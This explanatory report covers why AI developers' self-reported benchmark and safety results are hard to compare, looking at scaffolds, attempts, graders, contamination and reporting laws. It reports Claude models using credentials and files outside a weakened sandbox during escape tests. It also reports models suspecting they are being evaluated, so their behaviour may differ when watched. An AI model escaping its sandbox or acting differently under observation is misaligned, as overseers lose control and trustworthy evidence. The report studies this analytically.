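# Comparing AI developers' self-reported evaluation results, and the rules that limit how they may be ranked

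## What AI developers report about their own models

AI developers are companies or laboratories that train AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. They test their models before release and publish many of the results. In these tests, called evaluations, the tester gives a model questions, tasks or staged situations and scores what it does. Some evaluations measure ability, such as whether a model can repair faulty software. Others test for unwanted conduct, such as helping with a crime or lying about unfinished work. Results that a developer publishes about its own model are called self-reported or first-party, and results from anyone else are called third-party. Readers often compare different companies' self-reported results, although each company chose its own tests and ran them in its own way. Rules also limit how people may publish, compare, rank or advertise these results.

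Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Terminal-Bench 4.0 consists of 66 tasks in which a model uses a computer's command line to work on problems such as physics simulation and computational biology. The score is the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over repeated trials because a model may solve a task once and fail it the next time. The model also needs a scaffold, which is the software that passes it the task, runs the commands it writes and returns the output. The scaffold includes the model's tools, memory and retry logic. Elicitation is the tester's attempt to bring out a model's full ability through clearer instructions, better tools or more time to reason. A low score can therefore result from weak elicitation as well as from a weak model.

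Developers report their results in a system card, a document they publish with a model to describe its testing and risks. Some call it a model card or model report. A typical recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out on September 1 and runs to more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone, with safeguards that block some biology and cybersecurity work, while Mythos relaxes those safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic released successors to both on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

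### Inside one system card

The capability chapter opens with a table comparing the new model with older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software repairs, the new model scored 81.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.6%. Anthropic ran its own model at maximum reasoning effort and in most cases averaged five trials. It took competitors' figures from their system cards or from public leaderboards.

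Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores reflect more than the underlying model. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, though they differ only in their safeguards. Both ran in a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 37.3% comes from the public leaderboard, where it ran in OpenAI's scaffold, Codex CLI. Fable 5.1's 18.5-point lead over Sol may therefore reflect differences between the scaffolds as well as the models. The leaderboard offers a partial check on Anthropic's runs. It lists Claude Opus 5 at 51.8% and Claude Fable 5 at 44.5%, while Anthropic measured 52.3% and 42.0%, respectively.

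A model can score lower when set to a higher effort level. On the Extended version of FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored highest at medium effort, with 63.6%. At higher settings it made more small, unrequested edits, which the benchmark counts as failures. Adding an instruction to be brief reduced the problem, but Anthropic reported the scores without it to follow the official test. Another developer could have justified including the instruction.

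Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone cause mass harm. For biology and chemistry, Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. On two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. It scored 0.58 on a virology test with images, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. In a test of designing DNA fragments that would evade gene-synthesis companies' screening, it met every criterion for one of ten pathogens. Specialists also worked with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third rated it 0. For several of these tests, Anthropic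 used an earlier version without the safeguards against harmful requests, since refusals would have lowered the scores.

The company concluded from all this, "with some uncertainty", that the model has CB-1 capabilities and falls short of CB-2. It did not use a formula to derive that conclusion from the scores. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the same conclusion about the successor model but complained that outsiders can't tell how high a score would have changed it.

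Refusal and misuse tests check whether a model refuses requests it should refuse and still helps with harmless ones. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It was Anthropic's most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working. In another test, a version without safeguards ran a simulated influence campaign. It scored in the range of Anthropic's threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to have reached its ceiling and the targets were simulated people.

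Alignment tests check whether a model does what its developers and users intend when it has the chance to do otherwise. Anthropic mainly uses an automated audit, in which other Claude models investigate a model by putting it through staged scenarios. Each model went through a little over 4,100 investigations. Compared with other Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

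In a test that accompanied the November release, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), most of which a model could solve only by escaping, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But the new models were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being evaluated, and Anthropic accepts that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. Mythos 5.2 could have stayed within the sandbox more often because it suspected a test.

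### Why two system cards do not line up

Two days after the Fable 5.1 card came out, OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a competing model. Both companies used HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, and ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. For alignment, OpenAI used different tests, including whether the model respects warnings, how it behaves when its search tool is broken, and whether it declines a planted opportunity to cheat. In its summary, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its own GPT-5.6 Sol. The two cards show how each company thinks its new model compares with its last one, but give much less information about which company's model is safer.

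Comparison is difficult partly because each developer chooses the tests, the models to compare with its own and the settings. In Anthropic's summary table of capabilities, the column for GPT-5.6 Sol is blank in six of fourteen rows. The same table does include an unfavorable result, with GPT-5.6 Sol ahead by 92.5% to 90.0% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. Developers also drop tests for good reasons. Anthropic plans to leave the DNA-screening test out of future cards because it increasingly doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work biologically. But Anthropic made that decision alone, and it ends the series of results for that test.

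Developers are also not bound by a common evaluation method. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Conrad Stosz of the AI research nonprofit Transluce, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, says transparency is "quite poor overall right now". NPR adds that system cards can give little detail about how the developer reached its results. Small technical changes can alter a ranking. When Anthropic updated the software for its virology test with images, Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic reasonably does not regard the differences as meaningful, but a ranking based on either version would have looked equally firm.

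Competitors could not repeat some tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes one of OpenAI's measures of whether a model can speed up AI research, in which the model diagnoses failed experiments from OpenAI's own laboratory. In another, the model writes a fast program for an OpenAI chip. Developers also use different thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts dangerous-capability tests under the levels High and Critical, which have no fixed correspondence to CB-1 and CB-2. Cards can also change after release. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised the alignment section and expanded on the limits of the tests, noting that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

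### How voluntary the reports are

System cards began as a voluntary practice, and for the most part they remain one. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House under President Biden that they would test significant new models before release and publish reports on their capabilities, limits and safety evaluations. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks describing how they would assess severe risks and which risks they would treat as intolerable. Neither set of promises carried a penalty or fixed a test method. (The OECD runs a separate voluntary reporting framework, which grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process.)

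The latest pledge dates from September 29, 2026. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported for the Associated Press. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four layers:

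- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems

Reports under this scheme go to the board. The passages quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) include no commitment to publish results and no test method, although the companies did agree to meet and establish standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Eastland says in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that it has no legal weight. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord leaves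 open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, made some reporting mandatory when it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far third-party evaluators took part. "Catastrophic" here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a weapon built with the model's help or a model evading its developer's control. The state's Office of Emergency Services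 receives reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from models in internal use. Developers may redact trade secrets, and violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each. The law doesn't prescribe any test, so each developer describes its own method in its framework and must then follow it.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely follows California's law in requiring developers to publish a framework and report on new models, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It does not prescribe a test method either. A federal statute could displace both state laws. The White House has proposed a framework that would do so, but it had not been enacted as of July 2026, according to the legislative tracker AGORA (*White House National Policy Framework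 for AI 2026*, 2026).

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardized, state-of-the-art protocols, but it does not name any. This requirement has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. Developers can choose to show compliance by following the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign its safety chapter must send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model, including evaluations and their results. They have to publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The code sets standards for rigor and elicitation but does not list benchmarks. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions, such as when they cannot find anyone qualified, although NPR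 describes outside evaluation in Europe as recommended and not required.

In the Fable 5.1 card, whether reporting is required or voluntary depends on the chapter. Anthropic lists the Californian law and the European code among the regimes that its compliance framework serves. California requires large developers to publish summaries of results like those on weapons or on a model escaping control. Anthropic voluntarily included the coding scores, the medical benchmark and most of the tests of everyday refusals.

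### Who reads them

Buyers want to know which model does their kind of work best for the money. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*, written for banks, repeated OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 on legal tasks at one-sixth of the cost. Journalists tend to ask who is ahead. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* compared scores on FrontierSWE v2, a benchmark of very long programming tasks, where Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, GPT-6 Astra 65.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2%. The same article reported that Gemini led on AutomationBench, which covers business workflows.

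Investors also appear to read developers' benchmark tables for signs of which company is gaining. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's shares began trading and said the model beat Fable on a benchmark of multistep professional work.

Regulators have less use for rankings. Under laws like California's, they need to compare a model's results with a danger threshold, and a developer's conduct with the framework it published. Rival laboratories want to know how far ahead or behind they are, and they also publish results. When Anthropic copies OpenAI's self-reported figure into its own table, no one has rerun the test.

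## What makes two results comparable, and how differences of method break it

Two results are comparable when a difference between them reflects the models and not the way people tested them. A little notation makes the definition exact. Let S(A, t) be the score of model A under test setup t, where the setup covers the questions, the software, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. If one developer tests model A under setup t and another tests model B under setup u, the gap between their published scores has two parts:

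S(A, t) − S(B, u) = [S(A, t) − S(B, t)] + [S(B, t) − S(B, u)]

The first bracket is the difference between the models under a single setup. The second is the method effect, the change in B's score when only the setup changes. The results are comparable if the method effect is zero or too small to alter the conclusion a reader wants to draw. Readers of system cards normally see only the total.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, allow a rough version of this calculation. A harness is the code that runs a model through a benchmark and grades it, and it often includes the scaffold. Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the benchmark's standard harness and 97.7% with its developer's own, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. OpenAI's Astra scored 98.6% with its developer's harness. The gap between Astra's 98.6% and Fable's 79% is 19.6 points. The change of harness accounts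 for 18.7 of them, which leaves 0.9 between the models. Even that 0.9 can't be attributed to the models alone, because each company used different software. The order also depends on the harness, since Fable's 79% was a new high for the standard one, while Astra was ahead when each model ran in its developer's own.

### The conditions

Two results are comparable only if their tests measure the same ability, and the tests' names are a poor guide to whether they do. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross et al., 2025), a proposal from Meta for documenting evaluations, points out that two benchmarks of "reasoning capability" may define it in incompatible ways. Closely related tests can also lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model has improved. Fable 5.2 scored 60% on HealthBench, the benchmark of medical conversations, down from 62% for the best earlier Claude model, but it scored 67% on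 HealthBench Professional, up from 63%.

The models must also be tested on the same items from the same version of the test. Fable 5.2 scored 83% on OfficeQA, a question-answering benchmark, and 73% on its Pro version, so a table labeled only "OfficeQA" could be off by ten points. Some testers regularly replace their questions so that developers cannot train on them, but Bordes and colleagues note that this makes scores from different dates harder to compare.

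Two results are comparable only if they test the same kind of subject. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides the description of a subject into two parts. Identity conditions specify which model was tested, including its version and any extra training. The operational context covers how the tester accessed the model, its settings and tools, and how much computing it could use. A bare model and a model inside a scaffold are different subjects, so a score for one is weak evidence about the other.

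The same product name can cover more than one model. Help Net Security reports that when Fable's safeguards block a request, Anthropic serves an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. A tester who sent Fable biology questions could therefore be scoring two models at once. The evaluation nonprofit METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release, and thezvi notes that this version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR's findings about that ability therefore do not apply directly to the released model.

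Testers must also use the same procedure, including the prompt, number of attempts and effort setting, and the same scoring rule. The scoring rule alone can make a large difference. On OSWorld 2.1, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, Fable 5.2 scored 89% with partial credit for unfinished tasks and 55% under the strict rule. MLPerf, the industry's benchmark for AI hardware, enforces similar conditions through a rule on compatible results.

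### Reproducible, valid or documented, but not comparable

Comparability is easy to confuse with three other properties of a test result. One is reproducibility, which means that someone who repeats the same test gets the same result. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes how the team behind EveryEvalEver, a shared database of benchmark results, re-ran models on tasks from the public leaderboard HELM and mostly got matching scores. In another case, researchers at the AI company Hugging Face found conflicting scores for a single Llama model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and traced the conflict to different harnesses. Each harness could reproduce its own score every time, and the two scores would still not be comparable.

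A test is valid if it measures what its makers say it measures. Fable 5.2 did badly on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. Andon Labs, which runs the test, found that the model treated supplier failures and customer complaints as possible traps and took far less financial risk. Fable's low score is comparable with the other models' scores if they all faced the same simulation, but it is doubtful evidence of how Fable would run a real business.

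A test can also be valid without giving comparable scores. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. These tasks directly measure how useful a model is to Epoch. Another employer could run an equally realistic test with harder tasks or a lower standard, but its scores could not be compared directly with Epoch's.

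Complete documentation means that readers can find out everything relevant about how the tester got a result. The Meta proposal consists of 27 questions about a test. Two developers could answer all of them and still have scores that aren't comparable, though their readers would know in detail why. Scores can also be comparable with almost no documentation, as when a developer runs a private test on two of its own models under identical conditions and publishes only the scores. Outsiders then have to take the developer's word that the scores are comparable, because they cannot repeat the test.

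Readers usually can't check whether two results meet the conditions for comparability, because model providers document too little about their evaluations. In the EveryEvalEver data, providers named the platform that served the model in 2% of cases. They disclosed settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, in less than a quarter of cases.

### The number of attempts

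A developer who allows several attempts at each question and counts any success will report a higher score than one who allows a single attempt. The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Testers usually make a larger number of attempts, n, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of k attempts would include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

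C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the share of selections that contain only failures. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a question and gets three right. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from the ten, and 21 ways to choose five from the seven failures. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252, or about 92%, while pass@1 is 30%. The simpler estimate, 1 − 0.7^5, gives only 83%. It is too low on average, and the error is largest when n is small. The benchmark score is the average of pass@k over all questions.

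The number of attempts allowed per question, and the number that must succeed, can change a benchmark score greatly. A model with a 90% chance of solving each question in the easier half of a benchmark and a 20% chance in the harder half would score 55% with one attempt per question. If one success in ten attempts is enough, it would solve almost every easy question and 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, of the hard ones, for a score of about 95%. If all ten attempts must succeed, it would score about 17%.

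More attempts can also reverse an order. Imagine a rival that always solves 60% of the questions and never solves the rest. It wins by 60% to 55% on one attempt and loses by 60% to 95% on ten. Both rankings are correct. The single-attempt score matters to someone who will use the first answer, and the ten-attempt score to someone who has a cheap way of checking answers, such as a programmer with a good set of automatic tests. (An attacker who can keep trying is in a similar position, which matters for safety results.)

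Sometimes the extra attempts are less visible. In Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark, a model looks for 1,829 security flaws that others had already published. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. But thezvi points out that the lead shrinks when the tester limits the number of reports. A model that files more reports gets more chances to name a real flaw, and the headline percentage does not count false alarms.

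In majority voting, the tester collects many answers to a question and submits the most common one. This doesn't require knowing the right answer, so an ordinary user could do the same, though they would have to generate all the answers. Whether voting helps depends on how often the model repeats the same wrong answer. The earlier example model solves half the questions 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. With 64 votes per question, it will get essentially all of the easy half right. In the hard half, if no single wrong answer comes up more than 2% of the time, the right answer nearly always wins and the total score approaches 100%. If one wrong answer comes up 60% of the time, the right answer nearly always loses and the total falls to about 50%, below the single-attempt score of 55%.

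When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, it published a chart that showed two Grok 3 reasoning models scoring higher than OpenAI's o3-mini-high on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Grok's results included scores based on the most common of 64 answers to each problem, a method xAI labelled cons@64, for "consensus". The larger Grok model reached 93.3% with this method, but the chart gave no such score for o3-mini-high. OpenAI employees objected that xAI had left it out, and that both Grok models scored lower than o3-mini-high on single attempts. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similar charts. Those charts, however, compared OpenAI's models with one another.

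Babuschkin's reply shows that xAI was not alone in this practice, but the comparison is still unfair. A reader could not correct it by adding Grok's gain from voting to OpenAI's single-attempt score, because the gain depends on how each model's mistakes are distributed, and OpenAI's model might have gained more or less from 64 votes than Grok did. A fair comparison would have used either one attempt for every model or 64 for every model, and xAI had the single-attempt figures.

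### Tools, scaffolds and effort

Tools can add more to a score than a new generation of model does. On the Chartography benchmark, Opus 5.5 scored 64% without tools and 89% with them, while the newer Fable 5.2 scored 73% and 92%. Fable leads by nine points without tools and by three with them, but a table that compared Opus with tools to Fable without them would put Opus 16 points ahead. Tools add less when a model already scores close to 100%. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro went from 95% to 100% on AIME 2025 when it could run code. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 100% without tools, so a table that compared this with Gemini's score with code would show a tie.

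The effect of a scaffold is harder to predict. The harness raised Fable's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 18.7 points. But when the EveryEvalEver team ran models in different scaffolds, they found that the scaffold significantly affected cost and didn't necessarily improve the results. Readers therefore can't apply a standard correction for the scaffold.

People also disagree about what a fair scaffold is. Running every model in the same scaffold removes a difference of method but may favor the model that suits it best. Letting each developer use its own best scaffold tests something closer to what customers will buy, but part of a model's score may then be due to the developer's engineers. Either approach is defensible if the table is labeled with the one used, but mixing them within a column is not. The Terminal-Bench 4.0 comparison in the Fable 5.1 card is best read as a comparison of products.

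Reasoning effort is the amount of text a model may produce while working towards an answer, and developers offer it in levels. On Artificial Analysis's index, which combines several benchmarks, Fable 5.2 scored 62 at high effort and 65 at maximum. Gemini 3 Pro has a mode called Deep Think that reasons for longer. In Buntz's table of developers' own figures, it raised Google's score by 1.9 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 14 points on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The GPQA gain changed the ranking, because GPT-5.2 Pro's 93.2% falls between Gemini's 91.9% in ordinary mode and its 93.8% with Deep Think.

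More effort does not always raise the score. Fable 5.1, for example, did best at medium effort on one coding benchmark. Comparing all models at maximum effort is therefore not the same as comparing each model at its best. A third option is to compare models at equal cost, which is probably what most buyers have in mind, but developers change their prices more often than they update their system cards.

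### Prompts and graders

The wording of the prompt is also part of the procedure, and developers often don't report it. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting, designed a short standard form and tried it on three models, including the open model OLMo 2. OLMo 2's developers included no worked examples in the prompt for MMLU, eight for a set of school mathematics problems and 15 for a set of factual questions. The model scored 32.5 on MATH, a collection of competition problems, with four worked examples.

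The form for a Qwen3 model from the Chinese company Alibaba lists a score of 84.8 on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. The metric is blank and the prompt isn't described. Some of the 52-point gap must come from the models, because Qwen3 is newer and much better at mathematics. But the two scores also differ in their items and perhaps in prompt and scoring, and the two forms don't contain enough information to work out how many points each difference accounts for.

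The prompt's effect varies so much between models and tests that no single figure is useful. IBM Research puts the combined effect of such differences at up to 20 percentage points between nominally identical evaluations. More than two dozen harnesses are in use, and their differences are easy to miss. On a multiple-choice question, one harness may check which of the letters A to D has the highest probability as the model's next word, while another may compare the probabilities of the full text of each answer. The same model can be marked right under one rule and wrong under the other.

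Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* points out that language models are not deterministic, so the same version can give different results even with the same prompt and temperature. Running more trials averages out this sampling error, but it does not remove the effect of a difference in prompt or harness.

When the answer is an essay, a report or a design, scores also depend on the grader. Human experts are expensive and slow, so testers often use another AI model as the judge. Carro and colleagues advise against a judge from the same family as the model under test, because models tend to give higher scores to output like their own. If Anthropic graded with Claude and OpenAI with GPT, each might unintentionally favor its own models. Scores may also depend on whether a judge or a mechanical check does the grading. Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 on many tests with objectively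 right answers, but Opus still leads on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, where a judge rates the finished work. This is only suggestive, because the tasks differ as well as the graders.

### The case of SWE-bench Verified

For about a year and a half, nearly every developer reported results on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. It consists of 500 problems from open-source Python software. The model receives a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, and writes a change. Hidden tests then check whether the fault is gone and everything else still works. OpenAI assembled the set in August 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark.

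Not all the developers used all 500 problems. In August 2025 OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5 and Anthropic reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic's figure covered the full set, but OpenAI's covered only 477 problems because the other 23 did not run properly on its systems. GPT-5 therefore solved about 357 problems. Its score on the full set would have been 71.5% if it had failed all 23 omitted problems and 76.1% if it had solved them all. Opus 4.1's score falls inside that range, so the two published figures don't establish which model did better, even setting aside any differences in scaffolds.

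Scaffolds made a larger difference. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it reported two scores on the same 489 problems, 63.7% with a simple scaffold and 70.3% with a more elaborate one. The elaborate scaffold had the model write several solutions in parallel, discarded those that broke existing tests, and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. This raised the score by 6.6 points without changing the model under test. Ten months later, Buntz listed the developers' own results as 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, 80.0% for GPT-5.2 and 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. The 4.7-point gap between the highest and lowest was smaller than the gain from Anthropic's scaffold.

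In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: faulty tests and models' exposure to the benchmark in training. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), and those 82 make up about a sixth of the whole benchmark. Most often, the hidden tests required a detail that the problem description didn't mention. In one problem, a solution failed unless it gave a function the unspecified name `get_annotation`. Other tests checked for fixes to bugs that the model had not been told about.

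Training exposure means a model has learned from material containing the test problems or their solutions. Developers can collect this material by accident because the problems and their fixes are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models over 15 turns per problem to see what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some problems. Gemini could produce details of the task and the line numbers of the fix from only a problem's identification number.

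The two defects are worse in combination. If the hidden tests rejected good solutions from every model equally, scores would be too low but the ranking might still be right. But a model that remembers the original fix can supply details missing from the description, and so pass tests that other models fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, along with the software release in which that parameter appeared. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on a set of 500, which an equally skilled model with less exposure would have lost. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 were only 0.9 points apart.

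OpenAI's evidence is limited because it shows that all three models had seen some of the material but not how many points each gained, so nobody can use it to correct the old scores. A competitor was also slightly ahead of OpenAI on the benchmark OpenAI was abandoning. But the faults in the tests are specific enough for anyone to check, and OpenAI reported contamination in its own model as well as its rivals' models.

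In the replacement it recommended, SWE-bench Pro, the same probe found fewer and milder cases of exposure, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. That lends some support to the comparison in the Fable 5.1 card, where Anthropic's model leads GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Pro by 16.6 points, but lower exposure doesn't remove differences in scaffold or effort.

Developers can't make their results fully comparable just by agreeing on a method, because they finish collecting training data at different times. A newer model may have been trained on discussions of a benchmark that were published after an older model's training ended. Manheim adds that developers often target known benchmarks by training on similar material, which raises scores even if the actual questions never leak. Both effects tend to favor newer models on older public tests.

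### Who ran the rival's test?

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as that of a paid professional. In results Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, while Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%. thezvi singled out this gain as large and important, and took it as proof that Fable could do tasks that were impossible before.

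The meaning of the rival's 21% depends on where the score came from. If the benchmark's organizers tested all three models with the same scaffold and judges, the 20-point gap is good evidence about the models, or at least about how they perform in that scaffold. But if Anthropic tested its own models and copied Astra's score from a public leaderboard, as it did for competitors in the Fable 5.1 card, Astra may have had different tools, less time or a lower effort setting. The judges also matter, because people decide whether a logo or an architectural drawing is as good as a professional's, and a stricter group would lower the score.

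Anthropic could also have run Astra itself. That would make the judges and the scaffold the same, but elicitation could still be unequal, because Anthropic's engineers know how to get the best out of Claude and have little reason to spend weeks doing the same for a competitor's product.

The comparison with Opus 5.5 is more reliable under any of these assumptions, because Anthropic had good reason to get a good result from both of its models. A reader would still want to know whether Opus also ran at high effort and with the same budget. For a comparison between companies, Hong's approach at Epoch is cleaner, because a single outside tester ran all six models on the same tasks.

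### Comparisons that survive unlike methods

A gap can be too large for the known differences of method to explain. On RoboDojo, where a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and GPT-6 Astra 29.8%, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic said it ran the competing models in the same harness. A harness that merely suited Claude models should also have helped Fable 5.1, another Claude model, but it scored only 27.6%, slightly below Astra. Astra would probably do better in OpenAI's software, but it would need to gain 35 points to catch up.

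How large a gap between two scores must be to be meaningful depends on how the testers' methods differed. A two-point gap means little if only one model had tools. Even a thirty-point gap may mean little if only one tester gave partial credit, since the choice of scoring rule changed Fable's own score on OSWorld by 34 points. It helps to find a test of a similar model on the same benchmark in which only the method in question changed, and to compare the size of that effect with the gap.

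On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon leads Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4%. The best earlier Claude score was 42.5%, and thezvi attributes Fable's improvement essentially to spending more. If extra spending can add about nine points, a 2.5-point lead is almost no evidence of which model is better unless both had the same budget.

The other main case is successive models from one developer. If a company tests its new model exactly as it tested the old one, most of the conditions stay fixed, even if its method has faults. Fable 5.1 scored 56.3% on FrontierSWE v2 and Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%. If Anthropic used the same scaffold, effort and problems both times, the 13.6-point improvement comes from the model. Another company with a weaker scaffold might have measured the two models at 50% and 64%, and the conclusion would be the same.

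Results are comparable only if the protocol stays the same, and small changes to it are easy to miss. AutomationBench is again an example, since a customer with a fixed budget may not get the improvement that comes from paying for the extra work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 67.6%, which is 11.8 points higher than Fable 5.1's 55.8%. But Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, had already scored 60.9%, and Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor. Up to five points of the rise could therefore come from the change in safeguards rather than from greater skill at the command line.

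Sometimes the methods differ but the direction of the error is known. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, has used successive Claude models to search the Firefox browser for security flaws. Grinstead says that Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many flaws as Mythos 5.1 across their respective campaigns. The newer model searched code that had been repaired after earlier searches, so the remaining flaws were fewer and subtler. If the campaigns were of similar length, the doubling therefore understates the newer model's advantage.

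## Why safety results are harder to compare than capability results

A developer that reports a coding score has a strong incentive to elicit its model's best performance, because weak elicitation lowers the score and makes the model look worse. Weak elicitation also lowers the score on a test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon, but there a lower score makes the model look safer. A low score is also more convenient for the developer, because a high one can oblige it to add safeguards, restrict access or delay the release.

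Let M(A) be the best score model A could reach with perfect elicitation, and let e(A) be the amount by which the tester fell short of it. The published score is M(A) − e(A), so the gap between two developers' scores is

[M(A) − M(B)] − [e(A) − e(B)]

Competition on coding benchmarks pushes developers to get scores close to what their models can do. Weapons tests lack that pressure, so a model that scores 20 points below its rival may be less dangerous, or its tester may have given up earlier. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-6 Astra card that its evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do. Lower bounds can't establish which of two models is more capable, because a model that can score at least 40 may still be more capable than one that can score at least 60.

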